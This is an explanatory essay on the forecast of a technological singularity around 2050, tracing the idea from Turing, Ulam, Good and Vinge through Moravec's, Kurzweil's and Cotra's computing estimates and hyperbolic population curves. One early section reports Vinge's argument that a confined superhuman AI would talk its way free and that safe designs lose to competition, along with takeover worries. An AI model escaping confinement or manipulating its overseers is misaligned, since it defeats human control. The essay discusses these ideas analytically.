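# The forecast of a technological singularity around 2050 and the claim that people will no longer be able to compete with machines

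## What does the forecast claim, and where did the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or control. Popular accounts often put it around 2050. Many add that people will then be unable to compete with machines and will at most steer them. This combined claim seems to have no single author. It joins four steps, which different writers proposed at different times:

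1. Machines come to match people at nearly all work.
2. Progress then runs away, because machines take over the job of improving machines.
3. People can no longer compete.
4. People only steer: they set goals for the machines, check the results, and correct or stop the machines when something goes wrong.

Much of the confusion about dates comes from the vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all mental work, but writers use the term loosely. USI's *AI Singularity* (2024), an article from a Swiss university, treats AGI as a synonym for superhuman AI, which does everything a person can do "but at a higher level". AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a harder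 test than AGI because it covers physical work and cost as well as ability. Superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every mental task, is harder still. So forecast dates for AGI and the singularity can be decades apart without contradicting each other.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, with a constant doubling time. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise a date for the singularity, likes to illustrate it with the Human Genome Project, as Fortune reported. Seven years into a fifteen-year plan, the scientists had finished 1 per cent, and critics called the goal impossible. But 1 per cent that doubles every year passes 100 per cent after seven more years (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128). An exponential curve becomes very steep but has a finite value on every date. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with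 size, so the doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, the formula reaches infinity after sixteen years, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. Only hyperbolic growth contains a singularity in this mathematical sense. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil accepts that his singularity is not a mathematical one. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change too radical for present minds to grasp, and does not expect any rate of change to become infinite.

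### From Turing to Vinge

Worries about competing with machines and controlling them are older than the word "singularity". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing supposing in 1951 that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if they could, Turing thought, the species should feel greatly humbled. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a gloomier passage from the same year, in which Turing expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

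The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it as a memoir for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence includes no date or mention of thinking machines, and Ulam did not record which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function does not approach any single value, finite or infinite, so the phrase suits a loss of predictability better than a quantity that shoots upwards. It is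 hard to know whether Ulam meant it that strictly. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) admitted that he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which the conversation had lacked. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, the machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) later proposed that there should eventually be only one such "oracle", under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict.

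The next version of the idea, now widely quoted, came from Good (1965). He began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

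Later writers often drop the condition about docility, as an article on Gizmodo pointed out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the risks of advanced AI, ends the quotation just before it. The omission matters here because those are the only words in Good's famous passage about the fourth step. He made human control a condition of the happy outcome but did not predict that people would have it.

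Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces the printed use to a short piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In it, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. As a novelist, he also complained that he could see no way to set a realistic story more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war in between had held progress back enough to keep the world intelligible.

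Ten years later, Vinge (1993) put dates on the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it could come from artificial intelligence, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from links with computers close enough to make people superhumanly intelligent, or from biological improvements to the brain. He expected any of these to speed up progress sharply, and he supported this with a comparison to evolution. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still, he argued, would be ahead of us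 by a comparable margin.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and credited the word "singularity" to von Neumann, although Ulam had not written that von Neumann used it. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge himself considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

Vinge was much less hopeful than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. First, he argued that confinement would fail. If captors locked you in a house and thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Second, rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so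 competition between people would favour the dangerous models. Vinge had no evidence for either argument beyond its plausibility, and the second assumes that competitors cannot agree to hold back. He also described how he might be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Hardware improvement would then level off, and people would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

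### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of MIRI, distinguished three of them and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

*Accelerating change* is the meaning of "singularity" he assigned to Kurzweil. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when artificial intelligence will arrive.

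Vinge's meaning of the singularity is *the event horizon*, named after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and says you would have to play at its level to know where it would move. I think the example also exposes a weakness in the strong claim.

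 An amateur could not have named Deep Blue's next move, but could safely have predicted the result of the game.

*The intelligence explosion* is the meaning of "singularity" that comes from Good and that Yudkowsky himself uses. The core claim is that when minds can improve minds, each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. The strong claim is that this works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, and the process would die out. If it were 1.1, the sum would have no limit, and progress would surge until it met physical barriers.

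The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim because it predicts what superhuman minds will build. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, according to which such minds would work at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and progress would outpace Moore's law. The strong explosion and event-horizon claims also conflict with each other, although Yudkowsky gave no example. Anyone who expects machines to advance rapidly towards the limits of physics is already predicting what will happen after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

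A forecaster can still combine parts of these ideas without contradiction. Vinge, roughly speaking, used a smooth hardware trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive, and offered only analogies for what came after. It is much harder to defend a forecaster who dates the singularity from a curve, says that everything after it is unknowable, and then predicts that people will be in control.

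### How the four steps come apart

Machines could outcompete people without runaway improvement. Suppose that by 2040 a machine keeps accounts, drafts contracts and drives vans as well as the average worker, at a tenth of the cost, and that engineers then find no way to improve it. An accountant who charges the old fee would still lose clients to it. Vinge expected job losses before the singularity. He listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs as a sign of its approach, with truly productive work done by a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity.

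A runaway could also begin before machines match people at nearly all work. Good defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, but the loop he described requires it to be better at only one, designing machines. A system that excelled at chip design and programming might start the process while people were still needed for other work, such as plumbing.

Kurzweil accepts that change will be very rapid but rejects the idea that people must fall behind. He expects them to merge with AI, through virtual neurons in the cloud that extend the brain, and to enhance their own thinking quickly enough to adapt. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably an easier way to create superhuman minds than AI alone. How far such enhancement would keep people competitive depends on whether those who merge with AI still count as people. Fortune reported that Kurzweil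 expects "strictly biological" humans to be unable to comprehend the pace of technology.

The step about steering is the least secure of the four. Good made it a condition, Vinge denied it, and some people who build AI today do not expect it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who foresees permanent human disempowerment under a benevolent AI and prefers that to extinction. Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco but had spent only three weeks there, so this is weak evidence of what the industry believes. The claim is also in tension with itself, because setting goals and checking results is work that managers and auditors are paid to do. If machines match people at nearly all work, either steering is an exception or people keep the role for some reason other than being better at it.

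### Why 2050?

The 2050 date was in circulation by 1997, when the Australian writer Damien Broderick expected the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030", as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. It did not come from Vinge, whose predicted range ends in 2030. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 argument, he did not count the early 2030s as a singularity because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

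Journalists and publicists sometimes round his date up to 2050. USI gives it as "around 2050", and BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* has 2050 in the headline but 2045 in the text.

The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimates of computing power, extrapolations of world population and output, and surveys of AI researchers also point to dates near the middle of the century. These forecasts concern different events, so their agreement on the year is weaker support than it first appears. Survey respondents may be estimating when machines will do every task more cheaply than people, while a growth curve may give the year in which a formula for economic output reaches infinity. Some people in the industry no longer treat the singularity as a future event. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* reports that Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, declared in January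 2026 that it had already begun.

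## How did estimates of computing power lead to dates between 2040 and 2050?

Some forecasters predict when machines will reach human level by treating the brain as a computer. They estimate how many operations a brain carries out per second, project the falling price of computing forward to find when a machine could match that rate, and assume that the right programs will follow soon after the hardware. Moravec and Kurzweil made the best-known early calculations of this kind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a more elaborate one in 2020.

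### From the retina to 2040

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) starts with the retina, which processes images before passing them to the brain. He built robots that steer by camera, so the retina was the nervous tissue he could best compare with his own programs. According to Moravec, it detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, for the whole brain.

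That last multiplication assumes that brain tissue does as much useful computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called it "a risky extrapolation" and used chess to check it. When choosing moves, Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would be consistent with that figure. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third might have seemed just as plausible.

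Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also grew, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got about 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. This hundredfold increase amounts to fewer than seven doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles every year, it delays the forecast date by less than seven years. Forecasters who assume fast growth can therefore reach similar dates even when their estimates of the brain's computing power differ greatly.

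Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, used the estimate of 10^13 operations per second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers reached it early. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, but no humanlike machine followed. Moravec noted that robotics researchers did not have access to such computers, and he had already argued in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. This argument is reasonable, but it also means the theory can't be tested until the hardware becomes cheap.

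By 1998 Moravec expected home computers to reach his new figure of 10^14 before 2030. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities, and expected robots to surpass people "well before 2050". The 2040 date comes from a schedule of four robot generations, about ten years apart. A lizardlike robot with 5,000 MIPS would arrive around 2010, followed by a mouselike one with 100,000, a monkeylike one with 5 million and a humanlike one with 100 million. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) explained that he matched each animal's brain to steadily rising computer power, and that the timescale was probably too fast in the short run and too slow in the long run.

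This schedule assumes slower growth than Moravec reported. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in thirty years requires a doubling about every two years, but he wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s. He estimated that a brain was a million times as powerful as a typical personal computer of 1999. Closing that gap would take 20 doublings, or until 2019 at the 1990s pace. He allowed "30 or 40 years" instead, and in 2000 he shortened this to two or three decades. His date of 2040 is therefore about twenty years later than his own trend implies, and he could have defended an earlier or later date with the same data.

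### From $1,000 of computing to 2045

Kurzweil tracked how many calculations per second $1,000 buys. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reported that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this to the "law of accelerating returns", by which people use each generation of technology to build the next. He saw the same pattern in a chart of milestones reaching back to the origin of life.

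"The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, models the growth of computing power mathematically. In simplified form, let V be the power of computers and W the stock of knowledge about building them. Power is proportional to knowledge (V = aW), and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power (dW/dt = bV). Combining these gives dW/dt = abW, which is exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises and growth becomes double exponential, so doubling times shrink but computing power never becomes infinite. The model's weak point is its assumption that a and b stay constant. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, b falls and growth slows.

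Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He rounded the human population to ten billion, which gives 10^26 calculations per second for all human brains combined. According to a timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, computers to simulate an entire brain in 2025, and machine intelligence to match human intelligence by 2030. His date of 2029 for human-level AI therefore leaves about nine years to finish the software after the hardware becomes affordable.

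Kurzweil used a much higher threshold to date the singularity to 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he reasoned that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined, and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

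The mathematics doesn't single out this threshold, and several others could have served as "the singularity". An earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), used nearly the same brain estimate and gave a series of dates, which the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way listed in *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004). $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in 2023 and of the whole human race in 2049. One cent would buy a brain in 2037 and the human race in 2059. The dates also show how much acceleration Kurzweil assumed. Going from $1,000 to one cent is a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings. He allowed fourteen years for this for one brain, or a doubling every ten months, but only ten years for the human race, or a doubling every seven months.

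The 2045 date requires growth from 10^16 to 10^26 between 2020 and 2045. That is a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings, which means one every nine months. Kurzweil had never seen growth that fast over a long period. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he estimated that computing per dollar had risen a billionfold since he was a student at MIT, about forty years earlier, and predicted another billionfold rise in the next 25 years. The past rise therefore took roughly 16 months per doubling, and the predicted one would take ten.

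Computing power per dollar has since grown more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises by about 30 per cent a year, which doubles it every 2.6 years. At that rate, 33 doublings would take about 88 years. The starting point was also lower than he expected. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card that cost $699 in 2020, does about 3 × 10^13 standard operations per second. At that price, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13, less than a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's figure. The card's faster, less precise mode for AI work narrows the gap about fourfold. Unless computing power per dollar starts rising much faster, $1,000 will not buy 10^26 operations per second until after 2100.

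This undermines the calculation behind 2045 more than it undermines the expectation of powerful AI. Companies spent billions of dollars on computing rather than waiting for a $1,000 computer to match the human brain, and the computing used for the largest AI systems grew far faster than prices fell. The price of computing still matters for the claim that people will no longer be able to compete with machines, because employers compare a machine's cost with a worker's wage.

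### From training runs to 2050

A brain estimate measures how fast a finished mind runs, but a modern AI system also has to learn. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers, called parameters, over an enormous set of examples, which takes far more computing than running the system once. Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors* (2020) therefore estimated how many operations, or FLOP, it would take to train "transformative AI". In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half. This is a different milestone from Kurzweil's singularity, and a system might reach it without matching people at everything.

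Her "anchors" were guesses, based on biology, at how much computing training would require. The simplest is the computing that a brain does while a person grows up. The largest is the computing that all animal nervous systems did during evolution, nearly all of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Another uses the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters. For the most influential anchors, she assumed an artificial network that uses about as much computing per second as a brain, then estimated how much training it would need.

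For those networks, the calculation multiplies three numbers: operations per second, the number of training examples, and the "effective horizon", which is how many seconds of activity the system needs before it can learn whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second. Learning to manage a long project could take months per example. A reader commenting on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) quoted 22 trillion examples as the report's median. With that number and Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second for the brain, the arithmetic looks like this:

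| Anchor | Training operations (FLOP) | Compared with a run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years of a brain at Moravec's 10^14 per second | 10^23 | 5,000 times smaller |
| 30 years of a brain at Kurzweil's 10^16 per second | 10^25 | 50 times smaller |
| Brain-sized network, one-second horizon | 2 × 10^29 | 400 times larger |
| Brain-sized network, one-hour horizon | 8 × 10^32 | 1.6 million times larger |
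| Brain-sized network, one-year horizon | 7 × 10^36 | 14 billion times larger |

The training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and was among the largest published by then. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23. By Moravec's measure, that already exceeded a human lifetime of computing, yet GPT-3 plainly did not match an adult's abilities. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor little weight because artificial networks learn less efficiently than children.

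She then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. She expected spending to rise, chips to get cheaper, and better training methods to get more out of each operation. The product of the three is growth in "effective compute". She weighted all the anchors together and got a median date of about 2050.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, and gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. The most important reason was a change in what she thought a transformative system would need to do, which had little to do with the brain. She had assumed that it would need to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could automate the rest. She also thought developers could train a system for this narrower job on shorter tasks.

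Cotra made a larger error in underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), using a comparison by John Crox. Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. She had been roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she had expected training methods to become only 30 per cent more efficient each year, and they became three times as efficient.

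Cotra's estimate of how quickly training methods improve came mainly from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a broad, transformative task would be slower, so she lengthened the doubling time to about two and a half years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

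The table helps to show why the growth rate mattered more than the choice of anchor. With a one-hour horizon and GPT-3 in 2020 as the starting point, developers reach the computing requirement in 2037 at 3.6-fold growth a year, and in 2029 at 10.7-fold growth. Changing the horizon from an hour to a year makes the requirement almost 9,000 times larger, yet adds only about four years at the faster rate. Cotra's median was later than these simple sums suggest because she gave weight to harder anchors and did not expect spending to keep growing so quickly. Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which allows for AI that speeds up its own development, and got an estimate of 2030 for AGI.

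### Does enough hardware bring the software?

Moravec took his evidence from the history of his own field. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he pointed out that AI researchers had been stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. When power rose in the 1990s, programs began to read print and recognise speech, and robots drove themselves across the country. The timing fits his view, although researchers had also gained thirty years of programming experience by then. But in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), he allowed that devising the most efficient programs with humanlike intelligence "might be superhumanly difficult". Kurzweil also admitted, in Edge's *The Singularity*, that the software was "more controversial" than the hardware. He expected engineers to get it largely by working out how the brain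 works.

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed that expectation in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that fast computers are useless for this purpose without a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". In Kurzweil's equations, it means that b falls as W rises. They expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

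Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the genome that specifies it contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. The brain has trillions of connections, but it builds them by repeating patterns and then learning. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which got most of its knowledge by reading documents, not from programmers entering it by hand.

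The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks, because it limits only the length of the instructions for building a brain, and short instructions can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find these. The point about Watson proved more important. Large language models acquire most of their abilities by training on text, and their developers did not need a theory of human thought to build them, so Allen and Greaves were wrong about what this progress required. Kurzweil's route has not been vindicated either, since nobody built these systems by copying a working model of the brain.

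In 2021, Yudkowsky criticized the biological numbers themselves. He argued that a machine would use computing power differently from a brain, so the brain's total can't be used to work out how much the machine needs, which depends on ideas that researchers may not have had yet. He traced the mistake back to Moravec, who he said had predicted AGI for 2010. Readers called this unfair because the 2010 date in *Mind Children* was for the hardware in a supercomputer.

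Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework was useful for setting rough bounds on the date, not for pinpointing a year. This defends the report well but does little to support 2050 as a forecast. Alexander's retrospective gave each side some credit. By early 2026, no new paradigm of the kind he took Yudkowsky to be predicting had appeared, and progress could still be measured in effective compute. But Yudkowsky seems to have been right that the date would be earlier than 2050. He had argued that either current methods would pay off quickly or researchers would look for better ones.

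A more damaging objection is that the model has enough adjustable parts to support very different conclusions. One forecaster later recalled that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed each number to the one he believed, and got a median of about 2030. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, had warned that a complicated model's result could depend on one or two parameters. He was mainly worried about Moore's law and mentioned the forecast for training methods almost in passing, but that forecast was the biggest mistake.

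The success of large trained models since 2020 supports one important part of this tradition, because more computing, applied to general learning methods, has produced abilities that programmers could not write by hand. It gives much less support to the idea that software simply follows hardware. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute, a factor of 3.6 came from more computing and a factor of 3.0 from better methods. Measured in doublings, better methods accounted for nearly half of the growth. The two are hard to separate, however, because researchers used the extra hardware to test those methods. The models also learned from a huge supply of text that people had already written, which none of the brain estimates includes.

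Moravec proposed a test of his assumption in 1999. If it was wrong, he wrote, people would someday find specific skills that robots could not master even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. A single chip now has enough by his measure, since Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does almost 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in AI work, about ten times his figure. Yet robots that can do almost any simple chore, which he thought might arrive by 2010, are still not in ordinary use. Language models already write programs and prove theorems, which he had expected only from the last of his four generations of robots. The lag in robots may only mean that nobody has collected data on manual skills comparable to the internet's text, not that brains have some ability that computers lack.

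## Why do long-run curves of population and output point to the middle of the century?

Some forecasts extend the trend in a single technology, computing power, while others start from the growth of the human population, the world economy or "progress" as a whole over thousands or even billions of years. Unlike a price trend for computers, the formulas that best fit these long records reach infinity on a definite date, often between 2026 and 2060.

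### How a growth formula reaches infinity

If a population N grows exponentially, at a constant rate r, its yearly increase is dN/dt = rN. The solution is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting population, and N is finite on every date.

In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the rate is aN instead of r, so the yearly increase becomes dN/dt = aN × N = aN². The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/N, which shrinks as N grows:

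d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −a

So 1/N falls by the same amount every year: 1/N = 1/N₀ − at. It reaches zero, and N becomes infinite, when t = 1/(aN₀). Because aN₀ is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate. A population that obeys this equation and is now growing by 1.5 per cent a year has 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years left. If t* is the final date, then N = C/(t* − t), with C = 1/a, and each doubling takes half the time that remains.

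In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) solved the general equation dA/dt = kAⁿ, in which the exponent can differ from 2. A reaches infinity at a finite date whenever n is greater than 1, but the date is very sensitive to n, because the time left is 1 divided by (n − 1) times the current growth rate. At 2 per cent growth, that is 50 years for n = 2, 100 years for n = 1.5 and 500 years for n = 1.1. Kendiukhov also tried a weaker feedback, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A. A then grows double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's model with rising spending, and never reaches infinity.

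In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a reason why population might have followed the N² equation. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) sets out his model in full. In the model, people live at subsistence level, so any extra output feeds extra people instead of making anyone richer. Population L can therefore grow only as fast as technology A allows. Technology grows at a rate proportional to population (dA/dt = BLA), since more people have more ideas and build on the ideas that already exist. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, so dL/dt is proportional to L².

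Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population. The model also implies that when regions lose contact, the more populous ones should advance faster. That matches the historical order, in which Eurasia and Africa were ahead of the Americas, and the Americas were ahead of Australia and Tasmania.

### The doomsday formula of 1960

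In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula of this kind in *Science*, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve with the smallest squared errors. They got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

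with a typical error of about 7 per cent and a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. They reasoned that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle, which get in each other's way as their numbers grow. People can communicate and act together against nature, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive.

According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to population growth, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". He did not expect the population to become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted societies to keep their populations steady by having smaller families.

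The table compares the formula with the years in which the population reached each billion, as Johansen and Sornette list them, and with 2020. The last column gives the yearly growth rate the formula requires, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
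| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.6% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

For more than thirty years the formula seemed to underestimate the population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, pointed out that in 1994, about halfway to doomsday, the population was still above the formula's prediction. But the formula needed the growth rate to keep rising, and the rate had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968. It has since fallen by half. A large population takes decades to drift away from a curve, so its size is a poor early test of the formula, and its growth rate is a much better one. For early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

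### What could an infinity mean?

Researchers who fit these curves do not expect any real quantity to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette treat the infinite value as an idealisation that marks a change of regime, as when water boils. They compare it to a coin spinning to rest on a table. The coin's rattle speeds up, and in the ideal equations its rate becomes infinite at a finite time, but air drag and contact with the table stop the coin first. On this view, the formula can give roughly the right date for a big change without describing what the change will be.

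David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, similarly suggests in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that infinities show where a model leaves out something that has begun to matter. One omission is the time real inventions take to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows it to become enormous. Another is natural resources. When Roodman added resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy took off and then crashed as they ran out.

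So the same formula is compatible with a boom, a collapse or a levelling off. Population has so far levelled off. Even a firm date would not show that machines would outcompete people then, which would require separate evidence.

### From 2026 to the middle of the century

Johansen and Sornette used population from year 0 to 1998, world output over the same period, and stock indices, including a Dow Jones series extended back to 1790. They fitted a power law, a slightly more general version of the hyperbolic formula, and estimated the end date from the data. Population gave 2078, the Dow 2068 and the S&P 500 2067. All three dates are later than the 2052 given in their abstract.

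They got the earlier date by adding oscillations that speed up as the end approaches, so that the formula could also follow some of the bumps in the record. This cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. However, extra parameters always improve a fit, and the population record had few data points to support them. The best fit gave 2056, with a second solution at 2079. They then repeated the fit on eight versions of the population record, dropping early or late points or adding an estimate for 1999. Seven gave dates within 2052 ± 10, while the eighth, which stopped at 1970, disagreed significantly.

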